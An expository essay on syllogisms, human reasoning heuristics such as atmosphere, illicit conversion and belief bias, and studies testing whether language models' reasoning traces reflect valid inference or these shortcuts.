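# Heuristic shortcuts and valid inference in the reasoning traces of language models

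## Right answers, valid arguments and the difference between them

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. It produces text by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Present-day models usually write out some working before they answer a problem in logic or mathematics. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It often reads like a proof, and the final answer is often right.

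Neither fact shows how the model reached its answer. It may have followed steps that would give the right answer to any problem of that kind. It may also have used a heuristic, a procedure that relies on surface cues and agrees with logic on some problems but not on others. Psychologists have studied how people handle such problems for over a century, mostly using one small family of arguments, which language model researchers have adopted.

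### Validity and the syllogism

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which all its premises are true. "All fish can sing; all trout are fish; so all trout can sing" is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. A valid argument whose premises are also true is sound. Validity depends on the form of the argument, so the example stays valid if we replace "trout" with "sparrows" throughout. It does not depend on how anyone came to think of the argument.

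A syllogism is an argument from two premises to a conclusion, in which every sentence has one of four forms: All A are B, Some A are B, No A are B, or Some A are not B. "Some" means at least one and does not exclude all. The two premises share one term, the middle term, which does not appear in the conclusion. If the middle term is B, the first premise links A with B, the second links B with C, and the question is what follows about A and C. Each premise can take any of the four forms, with its two terms in either order, so there are eight possibilities per premise and 64 pairs of premises.

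In *Theories of the Syllogism*, a review of the psychological research, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) count 27 pairs of premises from which a definite conclusion about A and C follows, and 37 from which none does. Showing that none follows requires counterexamples. Suppose the premises are All A are B and All C are B. If A is cats, C is dogs and B is mammals, both premises are true and every affirmative conclusion about cats and dogs is false. If A is triangles with equal sides, C is triangles with equal angles and B is polygons, both premises are again true, but A and C are the same triangles, so every negative conclusion is false. Together, the two cases rule out all eight possible conclusions (four forms, each in two directions). Aristotle rejected argument forms in much the same way, by finding examples with true premises and a false conclusion.

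The figure of 27 rests on two assumptions, which *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) states beside a full list of the pairs. The first is that every term applies to something. "All B are A" and "All B are C" imply "Some A are C" only if at least one B exists. Modern logic does not make this assumption, since "all deserters will be shot" can be true of an army without deserters. Without it, five of the 27 pairs have no valid conclusion, which leaves 22. The second assumption is that a conclusion can start with either A or C. "No A are B" and "Some B are C" imply nothing that starts with A, but they do imply "Some C are not A". If conclusions had to start with A, only 19 pairs would have one.

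Logic textbooks give different totals because they count whole arguments and fix the order of terms in the conclusion. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) uses this method and gives 24 valid forms in traditional logic and 15 in modern logic, which excludes the nine that need the existence assumption.

The labels are more confusing than the totals, so it is safer to write the premises out. Logicians number the four arrangements of terms in the premises, but Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's arrangements 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the medieval 4, 1, 2 and 3. Bertolazzi and colleagues use "AE2" for "All B are A" and "No C are B", from which only "Some A are not C" follows. A reader who knows the medieval numbering will take it to mean "All A are B" and "No C are B", a far easier problem with four valid conclusions.

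### What a reasoning trace is

Readers see the trace as an explanation, but the model also uses it as a workspace, because each new word depends on everything already written, including intermediate results. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A single pass through a transformer, the standard architecture for these models, performs a fixed number of steps however hard the problem is. A problem that requires search may need many more, and the number depends on what the search finds. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model keep computing. In an idealised setting taken from Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer that may write t(n) steps on an input of length n can carry out any computation that a Turing machine finishes in t(n) steps.

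This result concerns what traces make possible, but a given trace may have contributed nothing to the model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Levy and colleagues, who treat the trace as an "externalized computational state", and Boppana and colleagues, who describe "performative" traces in which the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

### Three questions and four cases

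Someone who asks whether a model "really reasoned" could be asking whether the written argument is valid, whether the trace is faithful (meaning that it reports the factors that produced the answer), or whether the process behind the answer would keep giving valid answers on new problems.

A competent reader can settle the first question by checking the trace. For a long trace, Nwadike and colleagues require that each step be correct under the rules of the domain and that the steps fit with one another and with the conclusion. Faithfulness, the second question, depends on what happened inside the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through it, and unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer directly, bypassing the trace. Even a trace that carries this influence can be incomplete, because a hint it never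 mentions may still affect the answer through it. The third question concerns problems that nobody has yet posed to the model, so examining one trace can't answer it.

A trace can contain a valid argument without being faithful or coming from a reliable method. Suppose a model receives the premises All A are B and All B are C, picks "All A are C" at random from a list of options, and then writes a faultless derivation. The argument is valid, but the trace is unfaithful and the next guess will probably be wrong. Such luck need not be rare. Bertolazzi and colleagues offer nine options per problem, and for some pairs of premises four are correct. The lucky model lacks what philosophers call the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002), this relation holds between a reason and a belief only if the person holds the belief for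 that reason. Although the derivation is a good reason for the answer, the model did not choose the answer for that reason.

A second model, given the same premises, writes that it chose the conclusion beginning with "all" because both premises begin with "all". Suppose this is exactly what happened. The answer is right and follows from the premises, but the stated reason does not support it. The same reasoning would take us from "all cats are mammals" and "all dogs are mammals" to "all cats are dogs". So the trace is faithful, but its argument is invalid and the process will fail on other problems. Under the grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for faithfulness, a truthful record of "flawed but genuine" reasoning counts as faithful. Such a trace is useful because a reader can predict from it where the model will go wrong.

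The third model contains a lookup table with 64 rows, one for each pair of premises, and next to each entry a textbook proof. It finds the row, prints the proof and gives the answer. It will never miss a syllogism, and every argument it prints is valid. Every trace is also unfaithful, because the proof played no part in selecting the answer. (If it printed only the row number, the trace would be faithful and would contain no argument at all.)

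Like the first model, the last one starts with a guess. It then searches for a counterexample and, if it finds one, tries another conclusion, until one survives or none is left. For syllogisms, a finite search is always enough. This process is reliable and the final proof is valid, even though every candidate began as a guess. A heuristic does no harm as a source of candidates if a more reliable method decides which to keep. A trace that reports only the finished check omits some of the process but includes the part that decided the answer. If the first guess had been wrong, this model would have changed its answer, whereas the lucky model would have kept the wrong answer and written a justification for it.

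### A working definition

The third question separates inference from heuristic and suggests a definition. A process performs valid inference over a range of problems if its answers track the features that determine validity and no others. In a syllogism, these features are the forms of the two premises and the positions of the terms. The subject matter, the believability of the conclusion and the order of the premises are irrelevant. More exactly, let each problem have a form *f* and a content *c*, and let V(*f*) be the set of correct answers for that form, which for 37 of the 64 premise pairs contains only "nothing follows". A process P performs valid inference over a range if P(*f*, *c*) belongs to V(*f*) for every problem in the range. Real reasoners make mistakes, so in practice this is a matter of degree.

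A rule can ignore content completely and still be invalid. "Two alls in, one all out" is one such rule. Another is affirming the consequent, the step from "if P then Q" and "Q" to "P", which Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) use in *How LLMs Might Think* as an example of a bad rule that is formal and applies to any subject matter. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), by contrast, describes a system whose response depends on "the whole content-laden configuration" of a problem, so an irrelevant change of content can alter the inference, for better or worse. The paper proposes that people and language models both work this way. If so, both would meet the definition only over limited ranges of problems, which is a reason to state the range.

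One can object that the definition concerns behaviour, while "inference" refers to a mechanism. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic version of this objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. A machine searches the list for one that begins with the conversation so far, and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block judged that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". The table of 64 rows also looks up stored answers, and under the working definition it performs valid inference over syllogisms.

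Most philosophical accounts of inference also require more. Among those Gottlieb and colleagues review, Boghossian's requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requires the mind's architecture to contain the inference rule. A system can act in line with a rule without containing it, and it can also contain a rule but seldom follow it because of performance errors. Every account in the review counts a bad inference as an inference, so on this usage the second model above was inferring, though badly. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that language models, if they think at all, only associate. They argue that training changes a model's transitions much as conditioning changes an association, and that nothing else that directly changes those transitions amounts to giving the model a reason. Their claim could be true even of a model that got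 every syllogism right, so it addresses a different question from the one the definition is meant to answer.

Outsiders can apply the definition without first agreeing on a theory of inference, both to people and to commercial models whose internals they cannot inspect. It also does not disqualify a system for being built unlike a human being, a kind of chauvinism that Block was anxious to avoid. However, within the range, the definition does not distinguish a lookup table from a rule. And since any test covers only part of the range, the claim about the rest is an extrapolation, and knowledge of the mechanism would be by far the best support for it.

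Lookup tables are less of a concern in practice because they quickly become too large. Block considered the objection that his imagined lookup machine would need some 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was challenging a claim about the concept of intelligence. That answer doesn't help someone asking about an actual model. A table for two premises needs 8² = 64 rows, but one for chains of ten premises needs 8¹⁰, just over a billion, and one for chains of twenty needs about 10¹⁸. A model that kept getting long chains right could not be reading the answers off a table, but it could still be using a simpler shortcut. Almost every long chain put together at random has no valid conclusion, so a model that always answered "nothing follows" would do very well on them.

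### How much a right answer shows

A right answer is evidence that a model used inference only to the extent that a heuristic would have been less likely to produce it. The strength of this evidence is the probability of the answer given inference divided by its probability given the heuristic. If both are equally likely to produce the answer, the ratio is one and the answer is not evidence for either.

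Shortcuts often give the right answer on syllogisms. Answering "nothing follows" to all 64 premise pairs is right on 37 of them, or 58%. In the experiments that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird pooled, people were right on about 45% of the valid pairs, meaning the 27 that do have a conclusion, and 41% of the others. Psychologists use the term atmosphere for a rule that relies only on the quantifiers and negations in the premises. Bertolazzi and colleagues calculate that it predicts 62.5% of the correct conclusions on the valid pairs, but it gets none of the other 37 pairs right, so a test made up only of valid pairs would greatly overstate the rule's accuracy. Its matches with correct conclusions are not coincidental, since the medieval rules for sifting out valid conclusions contain the same principles, as Khemlani and Johnson-Laird point out. For instance, both require a negative conclusion when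 a premise is negative.

A model can also reach the right answer from memory. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from near word-for-word retrieval and from learned association, and they warn that when test and training data overlap, a test of reasoning can become a test of retrieval or association. A model trained on only three school mathematics problems of some type may have to work out the fourth, but after ten thousand it can probably complete the next by association and get the same score.

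Diagnostic items, which are problems on which the heuristic and valid inference disagree, are more informative. One example has the premises "all cats are mammals" and "all cats are carnivores". The rule about quantifiers gives "all mammals are carnivores", but the premises support only "some mammals are carnivores", so a model that relied on the rule would answer incorrectly.

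## The heuristics found in human reasoners and the answers they predict

To write a diagnostic item, we have to know which answer the heuristic gives, so we need to state the heuristic as a procedure that someone could carry out on paper. Psychologists have proposed several such procedures for syllogisms, and one for a puzzle about "if ... then" rules, to explain human mistakes.

### Atmosphere and the matching hypothesis

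In 1935 Woodworth and Sells proposed that the premises of a syllogism create an impression, or atmosphere, and that people tend to accept a conclusion that fits it. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird quote a compact version by Begg and Denny: if either premise is negative, the conclusion is negative; if either premise contains "some", so does the conclusion; if neither condition holds, the conclusion begins with "all".

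Revlis restated the idea in 1975 as a rule about plus and minus signs, which Bertolazzi and colleagues set out in full. Every sentence gets one sign for quantity (plus for "all" and "no", minus for the two forms with "some") and one for polarity (plus if affirmative, minus if negative). For each of the two, the conclusion gets a plus only if both premises have one. "Some A are B" is minus on quantity and plus on polarity, and "No B are C" is plus on quantity and minus on polarity, so their conclusion is minus on both and has the form "some ... are not". The rule ignores the positions of the terms, so it doesn't determine whether the conclusion runs from A to C or from C to A. It also produces a conclusion for every pair of premises, so it never yields "nothing follows".

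The atmosphere effect was stronger for valid conclusions, which Woodworth and Sells took as a sign that people also have a separate ability to infer.

According to the matching hypothesis, which Wetherick and Gilhooly published in 1995, some people follow a similar rule and give the conclusion the quantifier of the more conservative premise. A sentence is conservative if it commits the speaker to the existence of few things. "No A are B" is the most conservative because it does not commit the speaker to the existence of anything, "All A are B" is the least, and the two forms with "some" tie in between. Wetherick and Gilhooly sorted their participants into good reasoners, poor reasoners who tended to match, and poor reasoners who did not.

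Because of the tie, published versions of the matching hypothesis differ. For "all" combined with "some", Khemlani and Johnson-Laird list both "some" and "some ... not" as its predictions, while *The Probability Heuristics Model of Syllogistic Reasoning* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999) lists only "some". In both versions, matching predicts "no" for the 16 premise pairs that combine "no" with one of the "some" forms, whereas atmosphere predicts "some ... not".

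### Four pairs of premises

The table applies both rules to four pairs. Each rule allows the conclusion in either order, and the table shows the version that starts with A. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers in the six experiments that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird pooled.

| Premises | Correct answer | Atmosphere | Matching hypothesis | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All A are B; all B are C | All A are C | All A are C | All A are C | 88% |
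| (b) All A are B; all C are B | Nothing follows | All A are C | All A are C | 31% |
| (c) Some A are B; no B are C | Some A are not C | Some A are not C | No A are C | 44% |
| (d) All B are A; no C are B | Some A are not C | No A are C | No A are C | 1% |

A correct answer to (a) is not evidence of inference, because both heuristics also produce it. Both heuristics give the same wrong answer to (b), and more people chose that answer (47%) than the correct one.

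The two heuristics predict different answers for pair (c), but atmosphere still predicts the correct one. In the pooled data, 24% of people answered "No A are C", as the matching hypothesis predicts. This tendency has long been hard to explain by atmosphere. *The effect of structure on syllogistic reasoning* (1965) discusses earlier reports that people give "no" conclusions unexpectedly often when one premise has "no" and the other "some".

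Pair (d) is the hardest valid pair. If A is animals, B is dogs and C is cats, the premises are "all dogs are animals" and "no cats are dogs". It follows that some animals, namely the dogs, are not cats. It clearly does not follow that no animals are cats. When the subject matter made this less obvious, 79% of people concluded that no A are C or that no C are A. A reasoner who gets (d) right is therefore very unlikely to be using either heuristic.

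### How often atmosphere agrees with logic

More than one conclusion can follow from a pair of premises, and the 27 valid pairs have 48 correct conclusions in total. Atmosphere predicts 30 of these (62.5%), and it is never right on the 37 invalid pairs.

The result for single answers depends on how the reasoner chooses the order of the terms. On 22 of the 27 valid pairs, at least one correct conclusion has the form that atmosphere predicts. Someone who followed the rule and always chose the better order would get these 22 right, or 81%. Someone who chose the order at random would average 15, or 56%, which is above the human average of 45%. The five pairs on which atmosphere fails entirely, including (d), are the ones that have a valid conclusion only if every term applies to something.

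The matching hypothesis predicts a conclusion of the right form for 14 valid pairs. It fails on the five where atmosphere also fails and on the eight that combine "no" with "some". Human accuracy is lower when fewer of the two heuristics predict the right form. Averaging the percentages in Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's table gives 70% correct on the 14 pairs where both do, 23% on the eight where only atmosphere does, and 7% on the five where neither does.

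These figures suggest that people use heuristics, but part of the pattern has another explanation. According to Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true, draw a conclusion from it and may then look for a situation that refutes that conclusion. Problems are harder when people have to consider more situations. Chater and Oaksford point out that all eight of the "no" and "some" pairs, and all but one of the five, require three situations, so the theory predicts that they are equally hard. It therefore explains why both groups are difficult, but not why people do worse on the five.

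Atmosphere is also easy to mistake for sensitivity to validity, because its predictions overlap with those of logic. Trippas and colleagues reported in 2016 that people gave higher liking ratings to statements that followed logically, which looked like evidence of an intuitive sense of logic. *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?* describes five preregistered experiments that reproduced the effect and then eliminated it by controlling for surface features. People seemed to use atmosphere deliberately when choosing their ratings.

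### Illicit conversion

"No A are B" means the same as "No B are A", and "Some A are B" means the same as "Some B are A". "All A are B" and "Some A are not B" cannot be reversed in this way. For example, all dogs are animals, but not all animals are dogs. In 1959 Chapman and Chapman proposed that people reverse these forms anyway and reason from the result. The habit has some basis in experience, because the reversed sentence is often also true. In a study by Newstead and Griggs that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird cite, about a third of participants accepted the step from "All A are B" to "All B are A", and more accepted the reversal of "Some A are not B".

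Conversion explains the common error on (b). If a reasoner turns "All C are B" into "All B are C", the pair becomes (a), and "All A are C" follows. The atmosphere heuristic predicts the same wrong answer, but under conversion the reasoning is valid and only the converted premise is wrong.

The premises "Some A are B" and "Some B are C" can distinguish the atmosphere and conversion accounts. Both premises can validly be reversed, so conversion still predicts "nothing follows", whereas atmosphere predicts "Some A are C". In the pooled data, 61% of people chose "Some A are C" and 33% chose "nothing follows", which conversion alone cannot account for. The Chapmans explained errors on pairs such as "Some A are B" and "Some C are B" with a second principle, that people assume things with a property in common are the same kind of thing.

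Published scores for conversion need some care because the predictions behind them are inconsistent. In Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's table of predictions, conversion yields "some" for "All B are A; some C are B" but "nothing follows" for "Some A are B; all B are C", which is the same problem with the letters swapped and the premises reordered. Bertolazzi and colleagues reproduce these predictions and calculate that conversion agrees with logic on 33% of correct conclusions for valid pairs and on 86% of pairs with no valid conclusion. If people keep the original premises and add the reversed ones, as Revlis assumed, they would lose no valid conclusions, but they would answer "nothing follows" on only 28 of the 37 pairs where it is correct, or 76%.

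### The probability heuristics model

Chater and Oaksford's rival account makes predictions similar to those of the atmosphere account, but assumes that people are trying to do something different. Everyday conclusions are rarely certain. If we know that Tweety is a bird, we expect it to fly until we learn that it is an ostrich. Chater and Oaksford argue that people apply habits suited to this kind of reasoning to laboratory tasks, which psychologists then score by the rules of logic.

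The probability heuristics model ranks sentences by how informative they are, meaning how surprising they would be if true. "All" ranks highest, followed by "some", then "no", and "some ... not" ranks far lower. "No" ranks low because most properties apply to few things, so two properties chosen at random seldom overlap. The model's main rule gives the conclusion the quantifier of the less informative premise. The model predicts that people's second choice will be a weaker statement that this conclusion makes probable. For example, if the first choice is a "no" conclusion, the second is "some ... not".

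Another rule sets the order of the terms in the conclusion. If the less informative premise starts with A or C, the conclusion starts with the same term. Otherwise, it starts with whichever of A and C is in the other premise. For pair (d), this gives "No C are A", which 53% of people chose, while 26% chose "No A are C". Finally, people's confidence in their conclusion depends on how informative the more informative premise is, so they should answer "nothing follows" more often when both premises are uninformative.

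For (c), the probability model predicts "No A are C" as the first choice and the correct answer as the second. Chater and Oaksford's comparison of earlier experiments found no significant difference in how often people chose "no" and "some ... not" on such pairs, though the trend favoured atmosphere. When one premise has "some" and the other "some ... not", people mostly prefer "some ... not". Both atmosphere and the probability model predict this, while the matching hypothesis predicts no preference. The probability model also covers "most" and "few", which the older heuristics do not.

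The main weakness of Chater and Oaksford's probability heuristics model is in explaining accurate reasoning. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird object that the model's rules take no account of validity, so it cannot explain why some people are far more accurate than others. It also cannot readily explain why people improve when they retake the same test without feedback. Chater and Oaksford allow that some people may also test their conclusions for validity, but they do not describe how.

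### How well the heuristics fit human answers

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird pooled only experiments in which people saw all 64 premise pairs and wrote their own conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues give the average accuracy in these experiments as 44.63% on pairs with a valid conclusion and 40.97% on pairs without one. Choosing at random among the nine possible answers would be right about 11% of the time on the pairs without a valid conclusion.

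Accuracy varied widely around these averages, from 1% to 90% on single pairs. In two of the studies, each with 20 participants, the best person drew 85% of the valid conclusions and the worst 15%. Students at a highly selective American university averaged 55% in one study, and students at a non-selective Italian one averaged 37% in the other. "Human-level" performance on syllogisms is thus a low standard that varies with the people tested.

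To compare the theories, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird treated an answer as reliable if at least 16% of the participants in an experiment gave it. They then counted how many reliable answers each theory predicted and how many of the remaining answers it correctly left out.

| Theory | Reliable answers predicted | Other answers correctly left out | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | 51% | 85% | 78% |
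| Matching hypothesis | 59% | 74% | 71% |
| Illicit conversion | 44% | 93% | 83% |
| Probability heuristics model | 52% | 79% | 73% |

The overall scores overstate how well the theories predict people's answers. Most of the nine possible answers to a given pair of premises are rare, so a theory can score well by predicting very few answers, as conversion does. Atmosphere misses about half of the answers people reliably give. The best of the seven theories in the comparison, a non-heuristic one by Polk and Newell, scored 84% overall. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird concluded that none of the seven was correct. Chater and Oaksford had reported a much better fit for their own model, over 80% of the variance, but they estimated four of its parameters from the data and ignored the order of terms in the conclusion when doing so.

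Atmosphere and matching fail most clearly on "nothing follows", an answer that neither rule can produce but people often give, even when they have little time to think. In one experiment, participants had ten seconds per problem, and some premise pairs had no valid conclusion. They correctly answered "nothing follows" on 50% of these pairs when the terms were in the order A–B, B–C, and on 86% when both premises started with B. Atmosphere and matching cannot explain this difference because they ignore the positions of the terms.

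The atmosphere heuristic also fails to predict the effect of wording. "Only the authors are bookkeepers" is equivalent to "All the bookkeepers are authors". A rule that copies the mood of the premises should favour conclusions containing "only" when both premises begin with it, but just 16% of people's conclusions in that case contained the word. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird suggest that a better theory would combine heuristics that propose conclusions with a slower process that checks them.

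### Belief bias

Unlike the procedures above, which would work equally well on nonsense words, belief bias depends on subject matter. In its pure form, people accept a conclusion if they believe it and reject it if they do not. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested belief bias against logic while holding other heuristics constant. They used only "no" and "some" premises, which can be validly reversed, so conversion could not cause errors. Every conclusion had the form "some ... are not", which atmosphere favours for such premises.

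One of their problems had the premises "No cigarettes are inexpensive" and "Some addictive things are inexpensive". It follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is easy to believe. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" keeps the argument valid, but the conclusion becomes that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is harder to believe. In the first experiment, 24 students read short passages containing premises like these and judged whether a conclusion followed. The table gives the percentage who accepted the conclusion.

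| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Reasoners who used only logic would accept everything in the top row and nothing in the bottom row. Reasoners who used only belief would accept everything in the left column and nothing in the right. The students fell in between. Validity had no effect on their acceptance of believable conclusions but a large effect on their acceptance of unbelievable ones.

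A second experiment, with 64 students, varied the order of terms in the conclusion. Validity now mattered for believable conclusions as well, with students accepting 86% of the valid ones and 66% of the invalid ones. They accepted 62% of unbelievable conclusions when valid and 13% when invalid. A third experiment told people to answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed logically. They still accepted 67% of the invalid but believable conclusions, so misunderstood instructions are an unlikely explanation.

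Evans and colleagues considered three explanations for why belief bias is stronger on invalid arguments. People may check an argument only when they dislike its conclusion. They may also think it acceptable to go by belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion, as can happen with invalid arguments. Finally, the difference may come from the materials, because volunteers rated the "unbelievable" statements only about a point below the middle of a seven-point scale but rated the believable ones close to the top.

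In *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*, Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) had offered a more favourable account of human reasoning. They could explain 80% of people's decisions in one experiment by assuming that people reason rationally from their own interpretation of the premises, which may include illicit conversions. (Revlin is the Revlis of the 1975 model.) However, conversion cannot explain the results of Evans and colleagues, because all the premises in their experiments were reversible. Evans and colleagues also criticised a problem from Revlin's earlier work because the logically correct option was true in the real world, so choosing it did not show that logic had overcome belief.

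Evans and colleagues also recorded how people explained their answers. In the second experiment, 29 of the 48 people who gave explanations accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of these mentioned both premises, compared with one of the 19 who rejected it. This could mean that people who attended to the premises reasoned better, or that people cited whatever supported the answer they had already chosen. Mentioning the premises did not guarantee good reasoning, since all six people who accepted a conclusion that was both invalid and unbelievable had mentioned both premises.

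### Matching bias in the selection task

Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. In the version used in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026), the rule is that if a card has an odd number on one side, it has an uppercase letter on the other. Four cards show a 7, an even number, a D and a d, and the task is to decide which cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

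Only an odd number paired with a lowercase letter would break the rule. The 7 might have a lowercase letter on its back and the d might have an odd number, so these are the two cards to turn. Nothing on the back of the D or the even number could break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose the right pair, and a typical choice is the 7 and the D.

Wason thought that people were looking for cases that confirm the rule. Evans and Lynch (1973) and Evans (1998) instead favoured matching bias, in which people choose the cards that the rule names and ignore any "not". (The matching hypothesis about syllogisms is unrelated.) Both explanations predict the same choice for Wason's rule, so we have to add negations to tell them apart. In the next table, p and q stand for the cards that the rule names, here the 7 and the D.

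| Rule | Cards to turn | Matching bias: p and q | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p then q | p and not-q | Half right | p and q: half right |
| If p then not q | p and q | Fully right | p and not-q: half right |
| If not p then q | not-p and not-q | Wholly wrong | not-p and q: half right |
| If not p then not q | not-p and q | Half right | not-p and not-q: half right |

The correct cards are always the one that makes the "if" part true and the one that makes the "then" part false. Someone seeking confirmation always gets the first card right and the second wrong. With matching bias, whether the choice is correct depends on the negations in the rule. For the rule "if one side has an odd number, the other is not uppercase", the correct cards are the 7 and the D. Evans found that people still chose these cards, reaching the right answer by ignoring the word "not". Matching bias predicts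 this choice, but confirmation seeking does not.

Someone with matching bias would therefore get a perfect score on a test that contained only rules of the second kind. If the four kinds were equally common and only fully correct choices counted, the same person would score 25%, and someone seeking confirmation would score zero.

Subject matter changes the results here too. People do better with rules about what someone must or may do, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where the correct cards to turn are "blood" and "no gloves". The figure of under 10% is for arbitrary rules about letters and numbers.

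Oaksford and Chater dispute that the usual choice of p and q is irrational. They argue that people choose the cards most likely to be informative about whether the rule is true, as they would outside the laboratory. Someone who suspects that a certain fish makes people ill might sensibly ask people who are ill what they ate, which amounts to turning over the q card. This is a reasonable defence of the choice, but the cards that could refute the rule are still p and not-q.

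People's explanations of their choices reveal little about how they reasoned. When Wason and Evans asked participants for reasons in 1975, Evans and colleagues recount, the participants gave justifications that sounded logical but showed no insight into the bias that had apparently produced their choices.

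## Do models' errors match these heuristics?

Several groups have given syllogisms to language models and compared their answers with people's answers or a heuristic's predictions. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed study, tested the four sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model family. The researchers filled each of the 64 premise pairs with 30 sets of unrelated nouns, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, and offered nine answers: the eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". They prompted the models to think step by step but limited responses to 75 tokens (words or word fragments), which left little room to search for counterexamples.

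On the 27 pairs of premises with a valid conclusion, the best model was right about 75% of the time, and people about 50%. On the other 37, the models were almost always wrong, because they hardly ever chose "nothing follows". People also avoid that answer, but much less.

The models also shared some human mistakes. Given "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", people overwhelmingly conclude that no artists are chemists, and only 3% give the correct answer, that some chemists are not artists. PaLM 2 did very badly on this pair at every size. This is one of the five valid pairs on which atmosphere fails, and here it predicts the popular wrong answer. The two larger models did much better than people on "some B are A" and "no B are C", where atmosphere predicts a conclusion of the right form and the matching hypothesis does not. We would expect both results from a model that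 used atmosphere, although Eisape and colleagues did not test that heuristic. They also tested Llama 2, which struggled with "some A are B" and "all B are C", even though people find this pair easy and atmosphere predicts a conclusion of the right form.

mReasoner, a program based on the theory of mental models, has a setting that controls how often it searches for a counterexample to its first conclusion. In a comparison with PaLM 2, the larger PaLM 2 models resembled versions of the program that searched more often, even when only wrong answers were compared. This is weak evidence that the models searched for counterexamples, because when mReasoner finds one, it either weakens its conclusion or answers "nothing follows", and PaLM 2 almost never answered "nothing follows". The comparison also left out the 37 pairs of premises for which that answer is correct.

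### LLaMA-3 and the atmosphere rule

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the heuristics directly in 2024. They used small and medium-sized open models: Pythia, with up to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta's LLaMA 2 and 3, with 7 to 70 billion. The models received nine options in random order and could give two or three conclusions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct conclusion.

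LLaMA-3 8B scored 70.74% on valid pairs and 0.83% on invalid ones. Its scores were 63.70% and 0.81% when only its first conclusion counted. An instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests, scored 78.15% and 30.28%. No model in this part of the study matched the human average of 41% on invalid pairs.

One example had the premises "all chickadees are winged animals" and "all birds are winged animals", from which nothing follows about how chickadees and birds are related. LLaMA-3 8B restated both premises twice and then gave three conclusions: all chickadees are birds, all birds are chickadees, and some birds are chickadees. Belief bias cannot explain the second conclusion, because it is obviously false. The atmosphere heuristic fits both the first and the second, because it predicts an "all" conclusion with the terms in either order.

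The table shows how often atmosphere predicted the conclusions of two models. The last column gives the figures expected from guessing evenly among the nine options, calculated from the published list of predictions.

| Conclusions | LLaMA-3 8B | Pythia-1.4B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on valid pairs | 92.31% | 70.00% | 62.5% |
| Wrong, on valid pairs | 62.79% | 12.04% | 12% |
| Wrong, on invalid pairs | 82.97% | 24.37% | 25% |

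Atmosphere predicts 70% of Pythia's correct conclusions, even though it fits Pythia's errors no better than it would fit random guesses. Even a perfect reasoner who always gave the strongest valid conclusion would agree with atmosphere on 81% of valid pairs. LLaMA's corresponding figure of 92.31% is therefore the least informative in the table, although it is the highest. LLaMA's errors are much better evidence, since atmosphere predicts them about five times as often as it would predict random guesses on valid pairs and over three times as often on invalid pairs. The comparison on valid pairs rests on only 86 wrong conclusions.

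Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the model took the quantifiers in the premises as cues, which would also explain why it almost never answered "nothing follows". But the model may instead have relied on those cues because it was avoiding "nothing follows" for an unrelated reason, such as the format of the test. It would then have had to choose among eight conclusions, all of them wrong if the pair was invalid, and may have picked whichever sounded most natural after those premises. Eisape and colleagues describe a different test format that did get PaLM 2 to answer "nothing follows", so format probably matters to some extent.

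Illicit conversion, or reversing a premise, could also produce some of the same answers, including "all chickadees are birds". It is a different mechanism from an atmosphere rule or a preference for familiar-sounding text, but a model's answers alone don't always show which of the three produced them. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly behavioural and say a more complete one should connect the behaviour to its causes inside the model.

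### Training on nonsense words

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to get rid of the errors by showing LLaMA-3 8B five solved examples before each problem, but this did not help with invalid pairs. Even when all five examples had the same form as the test problem, and therefore the same answer, "nothing follows", the model scored 1.39%.

Fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, worked far better. The training problems covered all 64 premise pairs and used nonsense words, so the model could not rely on meaning. Accuracy rose to 94.94% on valid pairs and 97.13% on invalid ones. Atmosphere predicted none of the remaining errors on invalid pairs and 12.5% of those on valid pairs, about the rate for guessing.

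Fine-tuning made Pythia-1.4B much more accurate by the lenient measure, and it too scored above 90% on both kinds of pair. But 74% of its answers contradicted themselves, usually by giving "nothing follows" alongside a definite conclusion. When only the first conclusion counted, its score on valid pairs fell from about 91% to 63%. Fine-tuning also raised the share of its wrong conclusions on invalid pairs that atmosphere predicted, from 24% to 97%.

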